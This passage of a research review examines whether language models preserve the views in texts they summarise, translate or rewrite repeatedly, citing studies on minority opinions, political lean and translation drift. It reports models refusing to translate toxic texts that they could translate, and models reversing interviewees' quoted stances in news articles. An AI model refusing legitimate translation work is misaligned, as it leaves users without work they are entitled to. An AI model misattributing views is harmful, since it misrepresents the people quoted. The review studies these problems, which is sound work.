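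This fits the odds account of continuation, in which a model can nearly always give a reading that only a modest majority would choose. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, though, because 588 different people wrote the human morals, and one person writing a moral for the same story 14 times would also repeat themselves. The human answers differed only slightly more between languages than within them, so most of the lost variety was between individuals rather than cultures.

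When people from the same 14 language groups chose between a moral written by GPT-4o and one written by a person, they preferred GPT-4o's overall. Reader preference is therefore a poor test of whether a summary has replaced an unusual value with a familiar one.

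## Do minority views survive when many opinions are combined?

If a council asks a model to summarise two hundred letters about the park fines, the source text contains several positions, where a single article has one. A view can disappear from the summary because few of the letter writers hold it, or because the model's prior makes the model less likely to include it. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, a paper in favour of using AI to help large groups deliberate, note that minority views are often under-represented both in training data and in the summaries that models write. The majority view in the letters may or may not match the majority view in the training data. Most of the letters might call for repeal, for example, even if most writing on the web favours fines. A council that wants to know what people wrote can accept a summary that gives a rare view little space,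 but not one that reflects the opinions of people who never sent a letter.

### Three standards that can conflict

Suppose the council receives ten comments. Six want to keep the fines because rough sleepers drive shoppers away. Three want repeal because it is cruel to punish people for having nowhere to go. One wants the council to open the old gym as a shelter before it decides. A faithful summary could give each position space in proportion to its support, mention every position, or describe each one accurately, but it is hard to do all three in 30 words.

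| Summary | Words per position | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Most want to keep the fines, because people sleeping in the parks are driving shoppers away from town. Others call it cruel to punish people without homes. One wants shelters. | 18, 9, 3 | The gym proposal becomes a vague wish |
| Most want to keep the fines, because people sleeping in the parks are driving shoppers away and hurting local trade. Others want repeal because punishing people without homes is cruel. | 20, 10, 0 | The gym proposal disappears |
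| Six want to keep the fines to protect local trade. Three want repeal because punishing people without homes is cruel. One wants the gym opened as a shelter before deciding. | 10, 10, 10 | One person gets a third of the space |

The last summary is probably the most useful, because the council can see from the numbers how much support each position has. But this only works with a few positions. A summary of two hundred letters containing thirty proposals has to leave something out.

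Social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences, has a rule for that case called justified representation, which is discussed in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026). If *n* people contribute and there is room for *k* points, then in any group of at least *n*/*k* people who share a view, at least one must support one of the chosen points. With ten comments and five points, the rule applies to any two people who share a view. With three points it takes four people, so the rule would not protect the three who want repeal. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) used related methods to audit a machine-written summary of citizens' statements and found that calls to improve traffic flow were largely missing.

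Real models also trade one standard against another. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang and colleagues scored combined news summaries on five measures, including equal space and proportional space, and no model family did well on all five. Prompts that asked for fairness made the summaries from all three families mention fewer of the people and organisations in the articles.

### Do summaries represent people in the minority?

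*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested this with 3,000 written opinions, one from each of 300 Americans on each of ten questions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and then rated a model's summary from 1 to 5, including on how well it represented their own opinion. The researchers used these ratings to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, which reads one person's opinion and a summary, then rates the summary on four qualities, including representativeness, which it scores from 0 to 1. Across the four qualities, its scores correlated with people's at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model the researchers tested.

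They then collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI has changed people's lives, and defined a minority in two ways. First, they asked people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and counted everyone who said yes as the minority. Second, they used embeddings to find the most unusual tenth of the opinions, comparing each tariff opinion only with others that took the same stance and each AI opinion only with others on the same theme. The table shows how much lower the minority's representativeness scores were than everyone else's.

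| Who counts as the minority | Tariffs | AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who think most Americans disagree with them | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| People whose opinions are unusual | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| People picked at random, as a control | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.001 to 0.002 |

The judge's scale makes the gaps look smaller than they are. Its 0-to-1 range covers eight points, and people's 1-to-5 ratings take up only the middle four. A gap of 0.08 is therefore about 0.6 points on the 1-to-5 scale, and a gap of 0.02 is about 0.2. The largest gap also slightly exceeds the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models tested (0.622 and 0.550). The models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, but none as strong as the best models of December 2026.

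The meaning of the gaps is less clear, because neither definition picks out people with an unpopular stance. One person who claimed to be in the minority wrote that they weren't sure whether tariffs would help and that "more data is needed", which is not a fringe position. One of the unusual opinions came from someone who uses AI to help ferment kombucha. A short summary of 1,000 opinions should probably leave out that detail, and a vague opinion may score badly with any summary.

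Only about 9% of the people in at least one tariff group were also in the other. If the study's "intersection rate" is a share of all respondents, 18 people were in both groups, compared with about 12 expected by chance. The two modest gaps probably have different causes, and neither shows whether the models' priors played any part.

### Varying the mix of opinions

To separate the input's majority from the model's prior, a researcher has to change one and hold the other fixed. The input is the easier one to change. Let *x* be the share of the comments that take a particular side, *m* the share of its output that the model would give that side without any comments, and *w* the weight of the prior. The formula from the first section then gives the side's share of the summary:

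*y* = (1 − *w*)*x* + *wm*.

A single mix of comments isn't enough to tell how strongly the model's prior affects the summary. If half of the comments favour the fines and 60% of the summary does, the model might have a weak prior that is entirely in favour (*w* = 0.2, *m* = 1), or it might ignore the comments and always write summaries that are 60% in favour (*w* = 1, *m* = 0.6). With a second mix, in which 25% of the comments favour the fines, the summary would be 40% in favour if the model has the weak prior and 60% if it ignores the comments.

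Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2024), in *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation*, ran this experiment with political tweets. They gave nine older models (versions of BART, T5 and GPT-2) sets of 20 tweets that were 25%, 50% or 75% left-leaning, and used a classifier to label each sentence of the summaries as left or right. Their bias score is

(*P*ₜₗ − *P*ₜᵣ)/2 − (*P*ₛₗ − *P*ₛᵣ)/2,

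where *P*ₜₗ and *P*ₜᵣ are the left and right shares of the tweets, and *P*ₛₗ and *P*ₛᵣ are those of the summary. Since each pair adds up to 1, the score is simply the tweets' left share minus the summary's left share. That makes it possible to work back to the summaries' left shares, which are in the last row of this table. The other rows are what different habits would produce.

| Left share of the tweets | 25% | 50% | 75% |
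|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional summary | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Equal space for both sides | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The input's majority takes over (invented figures) | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Weak prior for the left (*w* = 0.2, *m* = 1) | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| The nine models | 45–60% | 50–64% | 63–79% |

A left-wing majority mostly survived, while a right-wing majority shrank from 75% to between 40% and 55%. The models seem to even out the two sides and lean left, rather than let the input's majority take over. The classifier was right about 92% of the time on tweets, and errors at that rate would make a 25% share appear as only about 29%. But it may have done worse on summaries, and these models were poor summarisers without further training.

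This kind of experiment can measure a model's prior but can't show where it came from. Preference optimisation can't explain the lean in these nine models, because none of them had gone through it. In newer models, a lean could come from the training data, the tuning, or both.

### News articles with a controlled majority

Yoo and Shin (2025), in *Fair or Framed?*, used newer models and a looser task. For each of 31 political topics, they gave seven models ten short interview statements under invented names. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning statements was 1:9, 3:7, 5:5, 7:3 or 9:1, and the statements were either all blunt or all indirect. Each model wrote five news articles for every combination of topic, ratio and style, for a total of 10,850 articles.

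They measured each model's prior separately, by asking it 1,116 times to choose between a left-wing and a right-wing statement. To find out whether this preference survived in the articles, they compared the two situations in which a side was outnumbered:

Δ = Pr(left-leaning article | left in the minority) − Pr(right-leaning article | right in the minority).

If a model followed the majority, or treated both minorities equally, Δ would be zero. A positive Δ means the left did better as a minority than the right did.

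| Model | Chose the left-wing statement | Left-leaning articles | Δ | Quotations with reversed stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92% | 51% | 0.161 | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 49% | −0.008 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93% | 49% | 0.025 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97% | 49% | 0.037 | 34% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 49% | 51% | 0.071 | 34% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 73% | 48% | 0.063 | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 95% | 62% | 0.254 | 34% |

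Yoo and Shin conclude that models amplify the views they favour when those views are in the minority, and follow the majority otherwise. The evidence is clear in only three models (DeepSeek, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-Small) and borderline in Mixtral. Even in these models, Δ compares the two minorities with each other, so a positive value doesn't prove that either got more than its share.

The measured preferences did not predict which models would treat the two minorities differently. GPT-4o chose the left-wing statement almost every time but treated the two minorities alike, while Mistral-Small had no overall preference but still favoured the left-wing minority. Across all seven models, the correlation between preference and Δ is only about 0.07. Seven models are too few to rule out a link, but anyone who wants to know how a model will handle a mixed set of opinions should test that directly instead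 of asking the model which statements it prefers.

With a 5:5 split, only about 11% of the articles were neutral, but an article counted as neutral only if its score was exactly zero. The slant of the headline and of the conclusion counted for two points each, and each ordinary quotation counted for one, so an otherwise balanced article that quoted one extra person from the left would count as left-leaning.

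### Quotations that change sides

The most alarming result, in the last column of the table, is that a third or more of the quotations put the speaker on the opposite side from the one they had taken. In one example, an interviewee called Hannah made a right-leaning statement, but the article had her supporting left-wing policies. The prompt required the models to quote people word for word and to mark any paraphrase.

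But the same prompt described the model as a reporter "who does not strive for neutral coverage" and allowed it to "combine, reorder, or rewrite statements to fit your stance". Yoo and Shin argue that the prompt didn't cause the reversals, because the rates differ significantly between models. But all seven models received the same prompt, so the differences only show that they reacted to it differently. Nobody knows what the reversal rate would be if the models were simply asked to report what people said.

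Some of the reversals may be mix-ups rather than distortions. If a model attached Alex's words to Hannah, the quotation would count as reversed even if every word was genuine. For most of the models, the reversals were split fairly evenly, as mix-ups would probably be, with 52% to 56% going from right to left. DeepSeek's figure was 67%, which makes a lean to the left much harder to dismiss. GPT-4o did the labelling, and it agreed almost perfectly with two people on a sample of 150 articles, though these were all about immigration and written by one model.

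Whether the cause was bias or confusion makes little difference to the person quoted. A summary that omits the gym proposal loses its author's view, and one that says the proposal's author defended the fines also attributes to that person a view they didn't express.

### Does it help to summarise each side separately?

One way to stop a majority view from crowding out a minority view is to summarise each separately. Deas and McKeown (2024), in *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives*, built a benchmark for this called PoliSum from a newsletter that collects left-wing and right-wing commentary on the same story. It covers about 900 stories, with roughly five passages per side for each. They asked 11 models for one sentence on the left's view and one on the right's. In one version of the task, the model received all the passages and had to identify which side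 each came from. In the other, it received only the passages from the side it was summarising.

The table shows how well each summary was supported by that side's passages, as rated from 0 to 100 by the program AlignScore.

| Model | Left summary, all passages | Left summary, left passages only | Right summary, all passages | Right summary, right passages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 30.1 | 52.1 | 40.5 | 52.7 |
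| Vicuna-7B | 30.7 | 47.3 | 39.2 | 58.0 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 36.9 | 50.7 | 51.7 | 61.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.4 | 42.1 | 51.8 | 53.9 |
| GPT-4o | 41.0 | 44.2 | 51.8 | 54.2 |

Sorting the passages first helped the weaker models a lot but barely helped the stronger ones, presumably because they could already tell the sides apart. The best current models would probably gain even less, though the tests included no models more advanced than GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

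AlignScore is unreliable for single summaries. For a story about Attorney General William Barr, it scored the left's summary 0.8 and the right's 94.4, although Deas and McKeown noticed no errors in either. It works better across many summaries. Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025) tested it in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* on 370 summaries they had built from known mixtures of correct and incorrect points, and it scored the more faithful of two summaries higher 77% of the time.

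Six politics students, five of them liberal and none conservative, rated GPT-4o's summaries fairly highly on the harder version, with all the passages mixed together. They gave them 3.2 out of 4 for stance, 3.2 for strength of feeling and 2.9 for reasoning. The website's own summaries got 2.9, 2.9 and 1.8, but they were only half as long, which left little room for reasons. Ri and colleagues improved a small Llama model's summaries by having it write nine and having a second model choose the best, which helped much more than elaborate prompting.

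Separate summaries ensure that each side is represented, but a minority view within a side can still be left out. All 11 models drew most heavily on whichever passage came first, and often based a summary on only one or two of the five passages. Someone also has to decide in advance what the sides are. The person who wants to open the gym belongs to neither side, so summaries for and against the fines would leave that view out.

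Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, tested a way to summarise film reviews without letting the writing model decide how to weigh them. Critics openly disagreed about at least one aspect of about 40% of the films. One model extracted each critic's verdict on aspects such as the plot and script, a formula combined the verdicts, and another model put the result into words. This method gave consistent results across models, but when models had to weigh the reviews themselves, only some strong ones, such as GPT-5, did well.

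The formula selects the overall description that has the least disagreement with the critics' opinions. If it simply adds up the disagreements, that description matches the majority opinion on each aspect. When seven critics like a plot and three don't, "good" conflicts with three opinions and "bad" with seven, so the formula selects "good" and the description leaves out the minority view.

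## Does translation carry a text's values into another language?

A translating model has to replace every word of the source text, but it has access to the whole text and doesn't need to leave anything out. As with editing, the model's prior should have little influence. So translation should be the task that best preserves values, and the largest study of moral language in translation mostly supports this.

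### Fifty thousand posts in Polish

Skórski had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate 51,744 English posts into Polish for about $200. The posts came from Reddit and Twitter and covered everyday moral disputes, American and French politics, protest movements and a hurricane. People had already labelled the moral foundations in the English posts. Skórski then checked the translations in four ways.

One check compared each post with its translation using LaBSE, an embedding model that represents texts in different languages in the same vector space. The cosine similarity averaged 0.89, versus about 0.30 for random pairs.

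Another check, centred kernel alignment (CKA), measured whether posts that were close together in English were also close together in Polish. Let *K*ᵢⱼ be the similarity of posts *i* and *j* in English, and *L*ᵢⱼ the similarity of their translations, both calculated after subtracting the average embedding for that language. Then

CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² · Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²),

where the sums run over all pairs of posts. It is 1 if the two sets of similarities have the same pattern. The result was 0.86.

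Claude Sonnet also graded the tone, slang, formatting and handling of names in about 200 translations from each of ten groups of posts. It found no problems in 94.6%, minor faults such as a softened tone in 3.9%, and serious faults in 1.5%. The serious category included bad grammar, refusals and reversed meanings.

The last check compared moral-foundation classifiers trained on the English posts with classifiers trained on the Polish ones, as described earlier. The table gives each classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random post with the label above a random post without it. Guessing would score 0.5, so the "kept" columns show how much of the English classifier's advantage over guessing remained in Polish.

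| Foundation | Reddit, English | Reddit, Polish | Kept | Twitter, English | Twitter, Polish | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.850 | 0.843 | 98% | 0.845 | 0.835 | 97% |
| Fairness | 0.776 | 0.771 | 98% | 0.843 | 0.830 | 96% |
| Loyalty | 0.785 | 0.775 | 96% | 0.806 | 0.792 | 95% |
| Authority | 0.801 | 0.785 | 95% | 0.837 | 0.818 | 94% |
| Sanctity | 0.766 | 0.765 | 100% | 0.813 | 0.802 | 96% |

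These losses are very small. By comparison, classifiers in the rewriting experiments described earlier kept only about half of their advantage over guessing, although they had not been retrained on the rewritten texts.

The similarity scores, the CKA and the classifiers in the table all depend on LaBSE, so they are not really independent checks. But Skórski also trained a different model, mDeBERTa, on some of the posts in each language, and the gaps were again below 0.02.

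Authority had the largest gap in both collections, and in tweets about All Lives Matter its AUC fell from 0.875 to 0.828. Skórski attributes this to differences in how Polish speakers express authority rather than to translation errors. That could be right, but no Polish speaker wrote any of these posts or labelled their moral content, so the study can't show which explanation is correct.

### What the checks could miss

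If a translator inserted a "not" into every moral judgement, the scores from retrained classifiers and embeddings might hardly fall, because both can miss a reversal, as explained earlier. CKA could also stay high, since posts on the same subject would remain close together.

Claude's grading is the only one of the four checks likely to catch a reversal. It found reversals in at most 1.5% of the sample, which suggests they were rare. However, the judge came from the same family as the translator, and none of its four criteria covered whether the translation preserved the writer's judgement. Kaliutau also found that judges can miss changed claims in heavily reworded text.

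Skórski's prompts also helped. They told Claude to preserve tone exactly, including vulgarity, sarcasm and aggression, and suggested Polish equivalents for English swear words. Skórski refined the prompts using a judge's grades on samples of translations. Someone who simply asks for a Polish version might get a milder translation.

The prompts could also make a text harsher. The prompt for tweets includes an instruction to leave "smh" ("shaking my head") unchanged, but its worked example translates the abbreviation, which isn't rude, as a Polish obscenity. In one of the errors Skórski prints, a Reddit user's "sleeping with her" became something much cruder.

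Skórski tested only one translating model, and only from English into Polish. Under the majority-prior hypothesis, translating Polish posts into English would be a harder test, particularly for posts whose values are rare in English-language text. The labels for hate-speech tweets were also hard to predict in either language. For care, the English classifier scored 0.506 on these tweets, so the equally poor Polish score is almost no evidence about what survived translation.

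### Testing for reversed stances

Translations sometimes reverse a judgement. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a Slovenian version of a history question that turned "in conformity without resolve" into a phrase meaning "with decision". In a French version of a medical question, a boy who had grown breasts became a female patient partway through. This error concerns a fact rather than a value. It looks like a prior expectation overriding the text, but it could also be a slip of grammar, since the same translation calls the patient "he".

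Single examples can't show whether errors favour one side. *Measuring Sentiment Bias in Machine Translation* (Hartung, Herygers and colleagues, 2023) compared the sentiment of texts before and after translation by three open models in five languages. It found some shifts, but none consistent enough to count as a bias.

In *Biases in Translation*, Shafiabadi and Yvon (2026) evaluated twelve multilingual models and found that none reliably preserved a text's stance in every language direction tested. They used two standard statistical tests, which can give conflicting results for the same translations.

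Suppose a model translates 100 letters about the park fines, 50 on each side. Ten letters against the fines come out in favour, and two letters in favour come out against. McNemar's test uses only the letters that changed sides. If *b* letters changed in one direction and *c* in the other, the statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (10 − 2)² / 12 = 5.3.

The test statistic is above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the usual 5% level, so the model fails. The two-proportion Z-test compares the share of letters in favour before and after translation, which rose from 50% to 58%. It gives *z* = 1.13, well below the 1.96 needed for significance, so the model passes. The Z-test is less sensitive here because it ignores which original each translation came from.

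Both tests check for a shift in one direction, so equal numbers of changes in opposite directions cancel out. Translations can therefore pass both tests without preserving the values of the original texts.

A model with no real bias, tested in 20 language directions at the 5% level, would fail at least one test about 64% of the time unless the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The finding that none of twelve models passed every test is therefore good evidence against trusting any of them blindly, but it doesn't measure how many texts changed stance. The tests also depend on the stance labels being equally accurate in both languages.

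Shafiabadi and Yvon also distorted some translations on purpose and confirmed that their test results changed with the amount of distortion. They argue that the usual scores for translation quality can't replace these tests, because those scores mostly measure similarity to the source or to a reference translation.

### Are some politicians translated better than others?

Lerner and Yvon (2025) used those usual scores to compare political groups in *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*. They had five open models translate 23,386 sentences from 2011 European Parliament speeches, in all 420 directions between 21 languages, and compared the results with existing translations of the same speeches.

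The study scored each translation with BLEU, which counts matching words and phrases, and COMET, a model trained to predict translation quality. For each pair of languages, it ranked eight political groups from 0 (worst translated) to 7 (best), then averaged the ranks. With a fair model, every group would average about 3.5. The table shows the averages for Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model in the study.

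| Political group | BLEU rank | COMET rank |
|---|---|---|
| United Left | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 5.08 | 5.47 |
| Greens | 3.81 | 1.06 |
| Liberals | 4.73 | 5.16 |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 4.65 | 5.81 |
| Conservatives and Reformists | 3.33 | 4.32 |
| Eurosceptics | 3.33 | 3.44 |
| Members in no group | 2.00 | 2.40 |

Translations were best for the three large mainstream groups and worst for the United Left and the unaffiliated members. Results for the other four models were much the same. Quality did not rise or fall steadily from left to right, but the pattern loosely fits the majority-prior hypothesis, since models might well be better at translating views that appear more often in their training data.

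Lerner and Yvon acknowledge, however, that ranks exaggerate small differences. This model's translations into English had an average BLEU score of 39.8 for the United Left and 41.6 for the Socialists, on a scale of 0 to 100. The two metrics also give different results for the Greens, who scored slightly above average on BLEU but second from last on COMET.

Perhaps the outsiders just talk about subjects that are harder to translate. Lerner and Yvon tried to account for this by using parliamentary committees as a proxy for topic, and political group still had a significant effect for most language pairs. But a committee is a poor guide to what someone is talking about. In the paper's sample record, the committee is transport and the sentence is about freedom of the press. Outsiders may also use more sarcasm or more unusual imagery, and controlling for committee would not account for that.

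Even a large gap in translation quality would be weaker evidence of value drift than a change of stance. Like the word-overlap measures discussed earlier, BLEU can give a low score to a faithful paraphrase and a high score to a translation that reverses the meaning. The United Left's lower scores could come from clumsy wording, factual mistakes or softened criticism, and only softened criticism would suggest that a model was moving the party's speeches toward the mainstream. Labelling the stance of the worst-scoring sentences and their translations would help identify the cause.

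### Hostile texts

Ordinary translation software seems to preserve a text's hostility fairly well, judging by the back-translation control in the polishing experiments. Chat models may instead soften a hostile text or refuse to translate it, because their developers also train them to avoid harmful output.

*Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta, compared two versions of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on toxic and harmless texts in 17 languages. The standard instruction-tuned version sometimes refused to translate toxic texts. The other version had further training on examples of translation and refused less often in every language.

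A program counted the refusals, and people checked a sample of the outputs it had flagged. All the flagged outputs in the Thai and German samples were real refusals, but only 40% were in Levantine Arabic, so the automatic counts are too high for some languages. The retrained model produced a valid translation of every text in the sample, which suggests that the original model could translate these texts but its tuning had stopped it.

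It is less clear whether the extra training also prevented softening. An English toxicity classifier did better with the retrained model's translations in 11 of the 17 languages. Some of that improvement must have come from fewer refusals, and the study doesn't separate this from any reduction in softening. The improvement was also concentrated in languages with plenty of text on the web, and for some of the others the classifier did worse.

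When a model refuses to translate an angry letter about the park fines, the council at least knows something is wrong and can find another translator. But if the model translates "cruel" as "regrettable", the council will probably think the writer has only mild concerns. A study that counts only refusals will not detect this softening.

### Should a translator ever soften a text?

Softening a translation can be reasonable. Swear words differ in force between languages, so a literal translation can be ruder than the original. Softening can also stop a quarrel from getting worse, and a company may not want its product to generate abuse in dozens of languages.

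The point about swear words is an argument for accuracy, and it doesn't justify making an angry writer sound calm. When the literal word would be too strong, a weaker one keeps the writer's attitude. Skórski did something similar by prompting for natural equivalents.

Calming a quarrel is a different task from translating it. Even when a user asks for this, it can't always be done without changing the meaning, because some toxic texts have no harmless version that means the same thing, as Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024) point out in *A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations*. Their system rewrites such a text anyway, then compares the two versions and warns the user that the meaning may have changed. A translation tool that softens a text on request could make the same comparison and give the same warning.

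The worry about generating abuse is harder to dismiss, because a faithful translation of an insult can still hurt the person who reads it. But moderators, courts and the targets of threats often need to know exactly what someone wrote. Meta's 2022 report on its NLLB translation models says a translation should neither remove toxicity nor add it, and the AUSIT code has a similar rule. A faithful translation, with a warning where the content may upset readers, seems the better default because readers can't correct for softening they don't know about.

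### The reader's customs and the author's attitude

Politeness raises a similar problem. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel, 2025) gives the example of a colleague who asks whether a report will be ready by five o'clock. An American might answer "No", while a Japanese colleague might signal the same doubt by replying "It is possible". A literal English translation of that reply would sound like agreement.

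Tenzer and colleagues had GPT-4.5 translate five American workplace emails into Japanese. The emails covered situations that strain politeness, such as refusing a request or disagreeing with a supervisor. One prompt just asked for a translation, another said the recipient was Japanese, and a third explained Japanese business customs. Fifty native speakers rated the tone of the translations and how likely they would be to comply. The researchers conclude that prompts tailored to the culture can make translations fit it better.

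An email translated into Japanese can follow Japanese customs and still misrepresent its author. If the translation makes a blunt disagreement hesitant, a Japanese supervisor may still understand that the writer objects, so the attitude is preserved. Or the supervisor may think the writer has only minor doubts. Politeness ratings don't measure which of these happened. Researchers could ask Japanese readers of the translation and American readers of the original how strongly the writer disagrees, then compare their answers.

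Adapting a text can also be the only way to keep its attitude. In *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) give a Chinese sentence that literally means "Do I have to give you an award?" They prefer the translation "What do you want, a medal?", which makes the sarcasm obvious to an English reader.

The experiments used sentences from novels in 12 language directions. The prompts were a plain request, one that prioritized the source's meaning, and one that prioritized the reader. GPT-5-nano scored the translations from 1 to 7 on five qualities, including fidelity to the literal content and naturalness.

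| Model | Fidelity: plain | Fidelity: reader first | Fidelity: meaning first | Naturalness: plain | Naturalness: reader first | Naturalness: meaning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.10 | 4.94 | 5.18 | 4.61 | 4.94 | 4.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 5.08 | 5.00 | 5.07 | 4.68 | 4.83 | 4.43 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.84 | 4.65 | 4.81 | 4.50 | 4.67 | 4.35 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.07 | 4.72 | 5.14 | 4.80 | 4.71 | 4.58 |

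For most models, writing for the reader made the translation more natural and slightly less faithful, but DeepSeek's became less natural and less faithful. The differences are small, and pairs of human judges agreed only moderately on such scores, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain. None of the five scores directly measures the author's attitude. The literal version of the sarcastic question could score well on fidelity as the researchers define it.

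With the plain request, most models' translations were closer to their meaning-first versions than to their reader-first ones. *ETHICA-MT* (Asscher, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) found a compatible result in six languages, using situations where ideas of a translator's duty conflict. Most models represented the source faithfully by default, and they varied in how well they could follow another principle when asked. So when a translation is adapted to its reader, the request is often a more likely cause than the model's default behavior.

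Proverbs are hard to translate because they express a value through an image. A Japanese translation of an Australian complaint about "tall poppies" might use the saying that the nail that sticks up gets hammered down. Both are warnings against standing out, but the Australian phrase is mainly about success and the Japanese one about not conforming. A literal translation would keep the image of the poppies but probably confuse the reader.

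In *Proverbs Run in Pairs*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested the translation of proverbs between English and four other languages. They scored translations from English against an equivalent proverb in the other language where one existed, and translations into English against a corrected machine translation of the original. A model could therefore lose points for keeping the image in an English proverb but gain points for keeping the image in a Bengali one. The researchers also found that small changes in wording had a large effect on automatic scores, which makes those scores a poor guide to whether a proverb's lesson survived.

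The models did well between English and German and worst between English and Bengali. Wang and colleagues link this partly to cultural distance, though German is also far more common than Bengali in training data. *Semantic Label Drift in Cross-Cultural Translation* (2026) similarly found that cultural similarity strongly affected whether a text kept its label. It also found that using a language model's cultural knowledge could make the drift worse, so more cultural knowledge won't necessarily make a translation more faithful.

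If cultural distance causes translation to distort opinions, the distortion should be about as large from English into Bengali as from Bengali into English. If models instead pull texts toward values that are common in English, opinions that are unusual in English should be distorted more, whichever language they start in. Distinguishing these explanations would require matched opinions written in both languages, with native speakers of each judging what the author thinks.

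## What happens when a text passes through models repeatedly?

One model might polish the park letter, a second might summarise it for the council, and a third might translate the summary. The second and third models never see the original. Researchers call this a transmission chain, and psychologists have studied chains of people since the 1930s, in experiments that resemble the children's game of telephone. A chain can reveal a change too small to notice in a single edit. If each step shifts the text in the same direction, the changes add up, and the final version shows where the models tend to take a text.

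### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose that each pass changes some property *x* of a text by the rule

*x*(next) = *a* + *b* · *x*,

with *b* between 0 and 1. The property stops changing when *x* = *a* + *bx*, which means *x* = *a* / (1 − *b*). This point is called an attractor. If *a* is 0.08 and *b* is 0.6, it lies at 0.08 / 0.4 = 0.2, and each pass multiplies the remaining gap by 0.6.

| Pass | Property | Gap to 0.2 |
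|---|---|---|
| Source text | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.416 | 0.216 |
| 3 | 0.330 | 0.130 |
| 10 | 0.204 | 0.004 |

A text that started at 0 would rise to the same point.

The majority-prior formula in the first section is a rule of this kind, with *b* = 1 − *w* and an attractor at *m*. With that section's numbers, the letter at −0.8 moves to −0.5, −0.275, −0.106 and then +0.02. The first pass only softens the letter's opposition to the fines, but after the fourth it very slightly favours them. A pull toward neutrality would never move the letter past 0, so a chain of passes can distinguish these two explanations even if all the source texts express minority views.

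If each pass instead adds only a random error of about 0.05 in either direction, the texts' average position stays the same, but the texts spread out by about 0.25 after 25 passes and 0.5 after 100. With the pull in the table, the same errors would never spread them by more than about 0.06. On a scale with fixed ends, random errors also eventually erase a text's starting position, so bunching is better evidence of an attractor than the loss of starting positions.

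*Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) compared language models' changes to short computer programs with random changes made by ordinary software. The researchers had the models change each program 300 times in a row, without selecting the better versions. In 87% of these chains, over 93% of the changes led back to a structure the program had already had. The random changes showed no comparable convergence. Programs have no political stance, but the studies of prose below lack a control like these random changes.

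### Perez and colleagues' telephone game

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of 50 passes with six tuned models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, two Llama 3 models, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. The 20 source texts were scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments, picked to cover a wide range of scores. The models were told to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it for a new text, or continue it. Each combination of model, text and task was run five times, for a total of 1,800 chains.

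| Property | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | A classifier's probability that the text is rude or disrespectful | Quickly fell to almost 0 |
| Positivity | A word-list score from −1 to 1 | Changed little when models rephrased, more in the other tasks |
| Difficulty | Estimated years of schooling a reader needs | Sometimes survived one pass but changed greatly over many |
| Length | Number of characters | Fell with GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama, rose with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral |

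To find the attractors, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a property's final value from its initial one:

final = *I* + *s* · initial.

The attractor's position is *I* / (1 − *s*), as in the arithmetic above, and its strength is 1 − *s*. At a strength of 1, the source text makes no difference to the outcome, and at 0, the attractor has no pull.

The line covers all 50 passes, so if every pass follows the same rule, *s* is *b* to the 50th power. A model that closes 1% of the gap in each pass would have a strength of about 0.39, and one that closes 5% would have a strength of 0.92. So a model can have a strong attractor even if each of its edits looks almost perfectly faithful.

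Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition, but this is weak evidence of a real pull, because chance errors in the initial scores flatten the line and make even a property with no pull seem to have a weak attractor. A straight line also allows only one attractor, while the positivity of texts from the two Llama models gathered around two values, so the estimated attractor could fall between them, where few texts end up. As a check, the researchers estimated the attractors from the first ten passes alone, and by eye the texts at pass 50 had moved in the predicted directions.

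The differences between tasks are better evidence. On average, attractors were stronger by 0.22 to 0.42 (95% credible interval) when models continued a text than when they rephrased it, and taking inspiration from it fell in between. But the comparison favored continuing, because the prompt told each model to output only its new text, so later models continued one another's text and never saw the source. A follow-up experiment avoids this problem by asking Llama3-8B to make changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". Attractors were again stronger when the model was asked for larger changes, except for length.

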